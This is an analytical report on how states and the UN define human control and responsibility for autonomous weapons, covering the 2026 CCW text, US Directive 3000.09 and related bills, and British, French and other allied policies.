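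The text was diluted further before it was adopted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that it no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and that its scope has narrowed from international law in general to IHL. The organisation blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". The following week, Austria's delegate complained, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

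The loss of traceability affects accountability. The British delegate had explained to the group that the term generally refers to being able to reconstruct the life cycle, data and decision logic behind a system's output, rather than to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. An investigator would need that reconstruction to find out why the munition mistook a civil radar for a military one. Britain was willing to drop the word if explainability stayed, but neither term was kept.

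According to the United Nations transcript, France's delegate listed more of the dropped provisions for the committee preparing the Review Conference: legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system changing its own mission parameters, the technical characteristics of testing, and "the practical implementation of accountability". Türkiye's delegate was still commenting on a subparagraph about mission parameters a few hours before the adoption, so the group seems to have dropped that one during the final evening.

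The wording on legal reviews, however, became stronger. The December draft had only "should" in that paragraph, and the same Turkish statement lists it among those that contained "must" that evening. But the chair had also reworded the paragraph to allow for "varying national obligations", which narrowed its reach. A state with no duty to conduct legal reviews under any treaty it has joined could still say that it was complying.

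Türkiye extended this reading to the human role. Its delegate stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. She added that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument.

Ukraine had argued nearly the opposite earlier in the week. Its delegate called the review of weapons "an emerging standard of international law" and thought that adopting the paragraph might help the standard develop, whatever kind of document contained it. He pointed out that some states outside Additional Protocol I have effective review procedures while some parties to it have none. Both governments joined the consensus. A lawyer citing the 2026 elements as evidence of what states consider binding will therefore find in the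 record a statement made to prevent that use and at least one that supports it.

The United States defended the outcome on different grounds. Its delegate praised the explanation of how control and human judgment relate to each other and to IHL compliance, and said the group had too little time for other topics, such as when states should review a modified system. Throughout, the United States had wanted the text to present something as a legal principle only if it was one. This concern is reasonable, and it also explains many of the text's uses of "should".

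### The push for a treaty

Support for negotiating a binding text had been growing while the text itself shrank. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to start negotiating in the CCW "on the basis of the rolling text" (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements*, 2025). By August 2026 the number was over 70, including 66 CCW parties (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, 70 of them parties. Those 70 are a majority of the CCW's 128 parties, but the CCW decides by consensus.

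The UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, adopted its third resolution on the subject in three years in December 2025. The resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), affirms that international human rights law applies to autonomous weapons alongside IHL. It also calls on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", a phrase that Stop Killer Robots singled out. In October 2026, by the ICRC's count, 163 states backed a call in the Assembly's First Committee to negotiate an instrument. These votes put pressure on the CCW's parties but do not bind them.

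The ICRC tried to show that the material for a treaty already existed. In a working paper for the final session, it urged the expert group to keep every element of the draft and let states start negotiating in 2027 (summarised in ICRC 2026). It also proposed that any binding instrument prohibit autonomous weapons that target humans directly and restrict all others to military objectives by nature, such as tanks or air-defence radars. The "military objects" of the December draft could include a lorry that an army happens to be using. The group adopted neither proposal. The restriction on targets would have been more useful to a commander, because it would have narrowed the range of mistakes she has to foresee.

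### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed opening negotiations on a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which relays an Associated Press report. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The News' *'Killer robots'* reported. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, and diplomats spent much of the last night working on a few words.

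Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on the word "develop" in the expert group's new mandate. The conference's Swiss president told reporters that some delegations had refused to include "negotiate". The group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. This goes somewhat further than the 2023 mandate, which required the group to produce only elements of an instrument, without addressing their legal nature. The group will still need consensus on both the instrument and the recommendation.

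Supporters of a treaty had given several reasons in the months before. Austria wanted legal clarity and feared "a myriad of national approaches" that would undermine the law. Bangladesh argued that states accept limits on a weapon when this serves their security, and that if they waited, technology might overtake what the group had agreed. The UN human rights office warned that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

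The opponents gave different reasons. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that existing law applies fully and that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. The American delegation asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups for legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges on how states apply IHL to these weapons. It said that developing an instrument would take more detailed legal and technical work than the group had done, and that how existing IHL rules apply to these weapons still needed elaboration. The weakness of this argument is that the group has been discussing the subject since 2017, and Austria had predicted that another deliberative mandate would not solve any of the outstanding issues.

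Reactions to the outcome were similarly divided. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though António Guterres, the Secretary-General, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. According to Anews, she said "the path to or possibility to have a legally binding instrument is still open". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told reporters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

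Some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the CCW, where no single government could block a text. South Africa and South Korea warned against this in September. South Africa's delegate feared that several forums would deepen divisions, and South Korea's wanted all the major states in the same process. A treaty written by its supporters alone could make the provisions on interfaces and training mandatory by changing "should" to "shall". But it would bind only the states that joined, and the governments that fought hardest over the verbs in September probably would not join.

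## The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment"

In November 2012, before governments had begun discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first edition of Directive 3000.09. In it, the US Department of Defense required that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The department has kept the phrase through three changes of president, but in June 2026 Donald Trump ordered it to update the directive.

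### From the 2012 directive to the 2023 reissue

The department's 2017 amendment to the directive only updated titles and references. Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary under President Biden, approved a full reissue in January 2023. The central sentence stayed almost the same ("shall be designed" became "will be designed"), and most changes were to the requirements around it.

In 2012 the US Department of Defense wrote that testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated. In 2023 it promised only "sufficient confidence" that they would, which is weaker but probably more honest. The 2012 edition also required a weapon to complete its engagements in a timeframe consistent with what its commander and operator intended, and the 2023 edition extended this requirement to geographic area and other constraints.

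The 2012 edition also required semi-autonomous weapons on drones to be designed not to pick new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 edition omits this rule. A drone intended to pick new targets by itself after losing communications would now count as an autonomous weapon, and senior officials would normally have to approve it.

The reissue also added the department's 2020 AI ethical principles. Under the first, personnel will exercise appropriate judgment and care "while remaining responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities". This is the closest the directive comes to the UN promise that humans retain responsibility, but it covers only AI, not a munition that uses simpler technology to match radar signals.

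### A rule about design

The American standard mainly governs how weapons are designed. An armed service meets it by giving commanders and operators the means to exercise judgment, so a commander who launches a well-designed weapon without much thought has not breached this part of the directive.

The department supports the rule with fairly concrete requirements. Trained operators must be able to readily understand the interface, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment. In the UN expert group's December 2025 draft, states only "should" provide understandable interfaces and training, so American officers already have a firmer entitlement to both than the draft would have given them.

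The requirement on time and area is less protective than it looks, because it holds the weapon to the commander's limits without restricting what those limits may be. If the commander of the radar-hunting munition sets a limit of twenty minutes over one stretch of desert, the munition must keep to it, break off, or ask for further input. The same rule applies if she sets six hours over the coastal district.

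The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or mines, although the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons. It also leaves out systems that are not weapons, such as software that suggests targets to a human planner. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, states that the directive does not cover the use of AI or protocols for testing it. That is true of planning software but not of weapons, since the 2023 edition requires rigorous testing of any AI inside them.

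### What "appropriate" leaves open

The directive's glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "operator", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment". An American government white paper of August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, gives the main official explanation. It calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context. The appropriate level can differ between weapons, domains and types of warfare, operational contexts, and even functions of the same weapon.

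The Congressional Research Service adds that judgment over the use of force requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A ship's captain who switches on a close-in defence gun because she expects a missile attack has made all four decisions, though she will not approve any of the individual bursts. The commander who releases the munition over empty desert has made them too.

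The 2023 edition of the directive indicates that judgment exercised in planning counts toward the standard. Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters formal development, officials must verify that its design allows appropriate judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", words that the 2012 edition did not include. Nothing in the directive requires a person to approve each engagement.

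The directive also does not ban any class of autonomous weapon, although the Congressional Research Service notes that news reports have often claimed it does. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed such weapons, but have said it may be compelled to if its competitors do.

The official explanation lists the factors that the right level depends on but doesn't explain how they affect it. Two officers could assess the six-hour mission over the coastal district and disagree about whether one decision at launch was enough, and neither could prove from the directive that the other was wrong. IHL might settle the matter if no human could assess the mission's lawfulness in advance, but then the American standard would have added little.

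### The duty of those who use the weapon

A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorises or directs the use of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, or operates one, to do so "with appropriate care". They must also comply with the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and against whom to use force.

This duty covers part of what the design rule leaves out. The service that designed the munition has failed in its duty if the screen is so confusing that the operator cannot tell a military radar from a civil one. But when the screen is clear and the commander sends the munition over a civil airfield without checking a map, she has failed in her own duty. The paragraph also applies to the superior who authorised the mission, which makes it harder to put all the blame on the operator.

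Most of the paragraph repeats obligations that American personnel already have. The main addition is "appropriate care," which the department does not define either. The requirement could matter when a launch breaks no specific rule but a sensible officer would have waited for better information. An investigator would still need another source, such as doctrine or training manuals, to show what a sensible officer would have done.

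### "Always in the loop"

In the summer of 2026 an unnamed defense official described the policy differently in a statement to NOTUS. The official cited Directive 3000.09 and claimed that a human operator "has always been in the loop" for autonomous capabilities. The official also said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions".

The directive does not require a human in the loop, and an autonomous weapon, in the usual technical sense, fires without one. The department exempts some of these weapons from senior review, including certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases.

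The official may have used "in the loop" loosely, to mean that a person always decides to launch the weapon. That would be compatible with the directive, but a minefield would also meet that standard, because a person decides to lay it. Or the statement may describe current practice. American forces would then be more cautious than their policy requires, and could stop without changing the policy. Either way, a legislator who took the statement at face value would believe in a safeguard that does not exist.

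A human in the loop would not guarantee good judgment. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. If a person approved that strike, as the official's account implies, the approval depended on the accuracy of that label.

The official also said that "the human operator and the chain of command" are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. This is closer to the directive, which imposes duties on those who authorise and direct a weapon's use as well as on those who operate it.

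### The orders of 2026

The directive came under pressure from January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department (which now also calls itself the Department of War) that aimed to create an "AI-first" force. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Hegseth ordered on 9 January that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, which implied that the department would reconsider earlier restraints. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and a public dispute followed.

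The strategy made Directive 3000.09 more important without amending it. If suppliers cannot impose limits by contract, the remaining limits are the law and the department's own policies, which the department can rewrite.

Trump ordered an update on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year after that. The new edition must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and be consistent with the memorandum's general policy on AI.

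That policy reveals little about the standard itself. The memorandum never mentions human judgment, though a classified annex was also planned. The White House's summary, *Fact Sheet* (2026), refers to preserving "clear lines of accountability" under the chain of command. But the memorandum's paragraph on accountability keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and does not mention responsibility for a strike.

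Another part of the memorandum could be stricter than the current directive. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Read literally, this is hard to reconcile with an AI-guided munition that nobody can contact after launch. The department could rely on the words "as needed" and reply that no correction is needed if the munition destroys itself when it finds no target.

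Outside observers disagreed about what the update would bring. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggested that the department might relax its thresholds for non-lethal or lower-risk systems while "retaining human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems". This was speculation, and the department has no such requirements to retain. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

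Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 reissue as a Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he and Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, wrote that people had already expected an update and that a clearer text could help the public. But they said everything depended on the update's substance, which was still unknown.

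On 13 August, three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the directive's edition of 25 January 2023. No reissued directive had come to light by early December. The department may still have met the deadline, because the law requires it to notify Congress's defence committees of a change, not the public. Until a new edition appears, the 2023 text is the latest one that anybody outside the government can cite.

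### How Congress might define the standard

Congress was working on the same problem through the annual defense authorisation bill. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version for fiscal 2027 that would put the American standard into law and, for the first time, attach a list of features to it. According to Liang, the committee also largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

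| Feature | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's bill, as described by Liang |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Not required for every autonomous weapon | Systems must allow supervision by human operators |
| Means to intervene | Clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Methods for intervention or termination |
| Fail-safes | The weapon breaks off or seeks input if it cannot keep to the intended time and area | Fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control |
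| Monitoring | Transparent feedback on system status | Adequate monitoring data for controllers |
| Records | Technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit | Records of target selection data and logic |

The bill would also require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This goes further than the directive, which requires a weapon's design to *allow* judgment, because the department would have to see that people exercised it. A commander's thoughtless launch could then count as a failure by the department. The committee added that systems must enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

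The provisions on supervision and intervention could have the largest practical effect. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of the main attractions of autonomous weapons is that they could operate where communications are poor or blocked. If every weapon must let an operator supervise it and step in, autonomous weapons may be unusable there. Much would depend on the final wording, for instance on whether a self-destruct timer counts as a method of termination.

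The requirement to keep records of target selection would help investigators more directly. If the munition struck the civil airfield's radar, investigators could see what it had detected and why it treated the signal as a match. The committee would also have the department's operational testing office check that systems work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, although the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Other provisions would create a repository of incidents and near misses and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

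NOTUS reports that the bill does not detail what human judgment would look like, while Liang presents the bill's list of features as an elaboration of the principle. Both descriptions are fair, because the list specifies what the weapon must provide but not what the commander must consider, or how much she must know, before she launches it.

The House version is shorter and leaves more of the detail to the Pentagon. It would require the department to update its directive, taking into account many of the issues in the Senate bill. In practice, this would add a congressional instruction to the one Trump had already given.

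Neither version had become law by early December. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate's vote a week earlier to take up its own bill, 50 to 46, fell short of the 60 votes needed. Committee staff from both chambers then began negotiating a compromise. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that the talks were in their final stretch and that party leaders were considering combining the bill with government funding. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate committee, also expected the defense bill and defense spending to "get resolved at the same time".

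If Congress does not finish the two bills by 3 January 2027, they expire and the work starts again under Democratic majorities. That might improve the chances of the Senate's definition, because much of it comes from a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee.

### A flexible standard or a defined one

The best argument for flexibility is the variety of weapons involved. A rule strict enough for a munition that searches a coastal district for hours might prevent a warship from defending itself. Defenders of flexibility also point to the pace of change. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be outdated within six months, and that the United States has to consider what its adversaries will bring to the battlefield. Horowitz said the department had drafted the current directive to be adaptable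 for this reason.

The pace of technological change is a weaker argument for a flexible standard than the variety of cases the standard must cover. New sensors and software may change what a weapon can recognise, but commanders will still need to know where it will search, for how long, and what else in the area might match its target profile. Congress could write those questions into law without naming any technology.

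People who want a defined standard mostly worry about who controls its meaning. The department wrote the phrase, decides what is "appropriate" in each case, and can replace the whole directive. Nguyen therefore wants Congress to codify the revised rules once they appear, which he thinks would turn a posture into a "clear, credible commitment". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the Senate provisions, argues that current law is not keeping up and that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm".

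Horowitz is not very worried about the update, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he also thinks Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions on force into law. The second point seems stronger. A perfectly reliable munition will still attack the airfield's radar if the radar matches its target profile, and its reliability doesn't help the commander decide whether to send it there.

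Flexibility and definition are also easier to combine than participants in the debate suggest. Congress could let the level of judgment vary and still require the department to write down, for each type of weapon, what a commander must decide before launch and what information that decision requires. An inspector could then compare the six-hour mission with that document. The Senate's list of features would give the inspector good records of what the munition did, but no statement of what its commander was supposed to consider.

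## British, French and other allied national standards

British officials already have to write something close to such a document. Since November 2024, the Ministry of Defence has required its teams to state, for every agreed use of an AI-enabled system, where people exercise control and who is ultimately responsible. France began by renouncing a category of weapon that no commander could properly command. Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have made broadly similar promises, but these give commanders less guidance.

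### Britain's 2022 policy

British policy rests on the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The ministry does not rule out AI in weapons, but it insists on "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. It says this could mean supervision in real time or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". A sailor watching a ship's gun is supervising in real time, while a commander who sets the radar-hunting munition's area, duration and target profile may be exercising control through parameters, even if he or she then cannot contact it.

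The ministry allows the second kind mainly for speed, since a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may have to fire faster than any person could react.

In an annex, the ministry states that Britain has no "fully autonomous" weapons and does not intend to develop any, by which it seems to mean weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement. The promise therefore does not cover many weapons that are autonomous in the usual sense, because somebody set their parameters. It is also hard to break, because officials decide case by case what involvement the context calls for, and any weapon they judge to have enough is by definition not fully autonomous.

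The ministry's responsibility principle is more demanding. Human responsibility for an AI-enabled system "must be clearly established", along with the means by which people control it throughout its life. The UN's principle (b) uses a similar passive verb and doesn't specify who must act, but the ministry adds a designated duty holder, who manages activities that could put lives at risk. Duty holders should not accept the lines of responsibility for a system unless they are satisfied that they can exercise control "commensurate with the various risks", which gives them written grounds to refuse a weapon that nobody can control.

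### The Lords' criticism and JSP 936

In December 2023 a House of Lords committee concluded in *Proceed with Caution* that the government had fallen short of its aspirations. It asked for an operational definition of autonomous weapons and for human control at every stage of a weapon's life. The government had told the committee that a narrow definition could quickly go out of date, and it did not adopt one in its reply. *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* did promise to work with allies so that any illegal, unsafe or unethical use would be "identified, attributed and held to account". But that promise follows a warning about adversaries, while the committee had mostly asked about Britain's own weapons.

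The UK Ministry of Defence gave a fuller answer eleven months after the committee's report, in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). It is an internal rulebook in which "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" a recommended one. The ministry bases the rules on "meaningful human control", a phrase used by campaigners, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement. That involvement can consist of parameters set in advance, so the British version of control is less strict than most campaigners want.

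The main text still does not define "autonomous system". The ministry says there is no consensus on the term, but for its own purposes describes an autonomous system as one that can choose a course of action from several alternatives without depending on human oversight. Automated systems, by contrast, only perform pre-programmed actions. A munition that compares radar signals with a stored list, using no AI, would probably count as automated and so would not be covered by JSP 936, although the 2022 sentence about human involvement would still apply to it.

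JSP 936 is clearer about who is responsible. Each of the ministry's large budget-holding organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that its AI projects have proper ethical assurance. Each year, the organisation's executive board must send a statement of that assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. When a system passes from developers to users, the receiving organisation's senior officer must understand and accept the risk. The riskiest projects need approval from the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, ministers. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

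If the munition destroyed the civil airfield's radar, the senior officer would answer for the organisation's processes, the duty holder for having accepted the risk, and the commander for the launch, under the law of armed conflict, which already bound her. James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, told the UK Parliament that the Secretary of State is ultimately responsible for AI in the department and the second permanent secretary is responsible day to day.

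JSP 936 spreads responsibility across many people and does not choose among them. The ministry writes that a system's behaviour is "not solely the responsibility of the operator or the duty holder", which should make it harder to blame a junior operator for a bad interface. The wording also raises again Richard Moyes's concern that if responsibility is spread over a system's whole life cycle, nobody ends up responsible. Moyes was a member of the ministry's AI ethics panel in 2022, but the panel did not help write the policy on autonomous weapons.

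The written statement mentioned above is probably the best protection against this. The ministry requires one for every agreed context of use, and if the context changes, somebody must re-examine both the control and the lines of responsibility. An investigator could ask for the statement covering six-hour missions over a populated coast, and would learn something if there were none.

It is hard to judge from outside how much of this happens in practice. In its cover note, the ministry describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were unfinished. Every major organisation in the ministry had appointed its senior officer by the time of the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the first report on the scheme, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. *Supporting Resources*, a list on a British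 military ethics website, now includes a second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk.

Meanwhile, the pressure to move faster has grown. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to get AI tools to front-line forces. The ministry had promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026.

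### France's line between full and partial autonomy

In January 2020, the French armed forces minister asked a new Defence Ethics Committee to consider autonomous weapons. Its eighteen members included generals, lawyers, doctors and engineers. The committee's reply, *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021), distinguishes two kinds of weapon.

The committee defined a *lethal autonomous weapon system* as one that can change its own rules of operation beyond the framework its users set, particularly on which targets to engage, and can compute decisions to act without a human commander assessing the situation. France had already renounced such weapons, and the committee wanted it to renounce manufacturing and exporting them too.

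With a *partially autonomous lethal weapon system*, commanders first assess the situation. They may then, under their own responsibility, task the weapon with identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets, within limits of time and space and under set conditions. The weapon must also have technical safeguards or built-in characteristics that protect against failure, misuse and commanders giving up their duties to assess the situation and to report.

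The committee objects to the first kind largely on constitutional grounds. French law reserves to the country's political authorities the freedom to decide how the armed forces are used, and a weapon that rewrote its own mission would take part of that decision away from them. It would also break the chain of command, offer no assurance that it would comply with IHL, and violate military ethics.

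France draws the line between partial and full autonomy in an unusual place. The radar-hunting munition selects and attacks targets by itself, which makes it autonomous under the most widely used definition, but France would class it as partially autonomous as long as it kept to its framework. In 2020, French parliamentarians had proposed a broader definition that included weapons that choose and engage targets on their own in a changing environment. That definition would probably have covered the munition. The official French definitions describe fully autonomous systems as ones that "do not yet exist", and some experts implied that they are unlikely ever to exist. In a footnote, the committee records the view that a machine that modifies its own programming is a contradiction, since a human must have programmed it to do so.

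France has therefore given up no weapon that it already owns. The refusal still has some use, because it rules out a munition that learns during a mission to attack a new kind of target. But the committee did not exclude exceptional cases in which a weapon that overrode its specifications gave an advantage that commanders could accept.

### The French conditions and the place of command

The committee would permit partially autonomous weapons only under five guarantees, which it labels the "5 Cs" (the C in the second stands for control):

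- **Command:** the forces keep a chain of responsibility, command and internal control.
- **Risk control:** they analyse risks, validate the weapon technically and operationally, and collect feedback from its use.
- **Compliance:** lawyers check legality throughout the weapon's life.
- **Competence:** soldiers receive instruction and training, and the authorities learn about the issues.
- **Confidence:** engineers qualify the critical automated functions, the state keeps control of hardware and software, and a formal document sets out who is responsible for what.

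The opinion is most specific about command. It says that for each mission the commander should define the target, the limits of space and time, the constraints and the rules of engagement. The weapon should never operate without this framework, and should be unable to leave it unless the chain of command intervenes. In an emergency, the chain of command must be alerted and must explicitly approve any new framework. Only the chain of command may change a mission's targets or cancel the mission, and one weapon may not give another a mission outside the original framework without approval.

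This is more useful to the commander of the munition than the British wording because it specifies what to write in the order, but it doesn't specify how wide the limits may be. She could define six hours over the coastal district as carefully as twenty minutes over the desert, and only IHL and her superiors would constrain her choice.

Military leaders remain accountable for the use of force, under the authority of the President and the government. The committee also wanted a map of everyone's responsibilities for each weapon, from design to use, but not a prediction of what a court might decide after an incident.

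The committee only advises the minister, but the government presented the committee's reasoning in Geneva. In a working paper for the UN expert group, France (2021) proposed that humans should always define the rules and the mission framework and "make critical decisions over the use of force". The last part is hard to reconcile with a weapon that may engage targets by itself, unless the critical decision is the decision to launch it. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, France repeated that states can keep sufficient human control over partially autonomous weapons through measures throughout the weapons' life cycle.

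In January 2025, the French Ministry of Armed Forces published a second opinion, *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025). It covers military AI in general and leaves the 2021 distinction unchanged, but places more emphasis on commanders' discretion. The committee now observes that the acceptable level of automation depends on the circumstances, and wants systems that let commanders adjust it. In a saturation attack, for instance, they must be able to automate certain tasks to keep up.

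The same opinion extends responsibility beyond the armed forces to manufacturers, programmers and even the annotators who label a system's training data. The UN text of 2026 has no equivalent provision. The committee also defends a commander's right to overrule the machine and wants the forces to treat the commander's doubts about its output as legitimate.

### Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan

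Australia's defence department issued its *Policy Settings for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* in March 2026. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the policy has three requirements: lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles, and proportionate controls. An officer writing there considers the policy right but says it lacks an operational standard. The doctrine that would supply one was still under review.

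The officer describes a commander with ninety seconds to approve a target that a partner country's AI has recommended. She asks her legal adviser whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own, but no published Australian doctrine answers the question. The officer writes that, in practice, Australians deployed with allies follow whichever standard the partner built into the tool. The Australian commander remains responsible under Australian law. The example concerns decision support rather than an autonomous weapon, but the gap would be at least as wide for a munition bought from an ally.

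Germany has mostly stated its policy in a sentence in coalition agreements. The parties that formed the 2021 government rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely outside human control and promised to work for an international ban. Their agreement was a political bargain, and that government left office in 2025. The sentence doesn't specify who is responsible, but the Soldiers Act partly fills that gap by making superiors responsible for the orders they give. It remains unclear how much control is enough to keep a weapon from being "completely" outside human control.

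Dutch policy goes back to 2015, when the government's advisory bodies on international affairs and international law published a joint report on meaningful human control. They defined an autonomous weapon as one that, after humans decide to deploy it, selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria in an attack that humans cannot stop once it has begun. The government adopted the definition. The advisers thought that people could exercise meaningful control in the "wider loop" by choosing targets, weapons and circumstances before launch. In their view, the people who decide to deploy the weapon are responsible for it, and there is no accountability gap as long as people make that decision. The report does not specify how much those people must know.

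The positions of Germany, the Netherlands and France later converged. In 2022 they joined four other European states in proposing that the expert group outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons.

Japan's defence ministry applies its standards earlier, during research and development. In its June 2025 guidelines on AI in defence equipment, it told officials to sort projects by risk and put the high-risk ones through legal, policy and technical review. The ministry will not develop a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and each project must make human responsibility clear. The guidelines cover development, so they offer little help to an officer deciding whether to launch a finished weapon.

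### The wordings compared

| Country | Who must be involved | At which stage | By what standard | Named office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Duty holders, commanders and operators | Development to decommissioning | "Context-appropriate human involvement" that achieves meaningful human control | Responsible AI Senior Officer; second permanent secretary |
| France | The military chain of command | Before each mission, and before any change to its framework | A commander's assessment of the situation and a framework the weapon cannot leave | The chain of command, under the President and government |
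| Australia | The commander who authorises force | No operational standard published yet | Lawfulness, values-based principles, proportionate controls | None specific to a strike |
| Germany | A human, otherwise unspecified | Unspecified | Not completely outside human control | None |
| Netherlands | Those who plan and decide on deployment | Before launch | Meaningful human control in the wider loop | None |
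| Japan | Ministry reviewers | Research and development | No fully autonomous lethal weapons; clear human responsibility | The defence ministry |

The British and French standards are hard to rank. Britain names officials who must answer for the system, while France specifies what a commander must decide before using it. A ministry drafting its own rule could include both requirements.

### A munition that loses its data link

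Suppose the commander releases the munition to search a stretch of desert for an hour, with one model of air-defence radar as the approved target. An operator can watch its progress and cancel the attack. After ten minutes, enemy jamming cuts the data link. The munition flies on, finds a matching radar, and destroys it.

The Dutch policy most clearly permits a weapon to continue its attack after jamming cuts the link to its operator, because it defines autonomous weapons as ones nobody can stop after launch and requires human control only before then. Britain would probably permit it too. The 2022 policy accepts preset parameters as a form of human involvement, so losing live supervision does not by itself breach it. But if JSP 936 applies, the duty holder must have accepted the risk, and the written statement of control must cover flight without a link. If the agreed use depended on an operator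 who could intervene, the jamming has changed the context and nobody has re-examined it.

Under French policy, the munition has not become fully autonomous, because it has stayed within its set area, time and target type. The committee listed self-destruction on loss of communication as only one of several ways to let humans take control, alongside measures such as tracking the weapon or ordering it home. But a commander who has lost contact with the munition can no longer assess its situation or cancel its mission, and the committee wanted safeguards for the commander's duty to assess the situation. French policy probably permits the strike if the mission order covered a lost link and the limits were tight. Otherwise, a French lawyer would have good grounds to object.

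The German sentence could support either answer. The commander controlled the launch, so the munition was never completely outside human control, unless one counts only the time after the jamming began. Japan's reviewers would have faced the question years earlier, when engineers proposed a munition that could continue on its own, and might have rejected it. The Australian policy, as The Cove describes it, leaves the matter to general law. In 2023, the United States dropped its own lost-link rule, which covered semi-autonomous drones.

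The answers change if the operator was supposed to approve each strike and the software switched to autonomous mode when the link failed. A French commander's framework would have included that approval, and the munition should not have been able to strike without it. British officials would have to show that somebody had agreed to the autonomous mode in advance. The Dutch advisers' reasoning also fails, because the people who launched the munition had decided on a different kind of attack.

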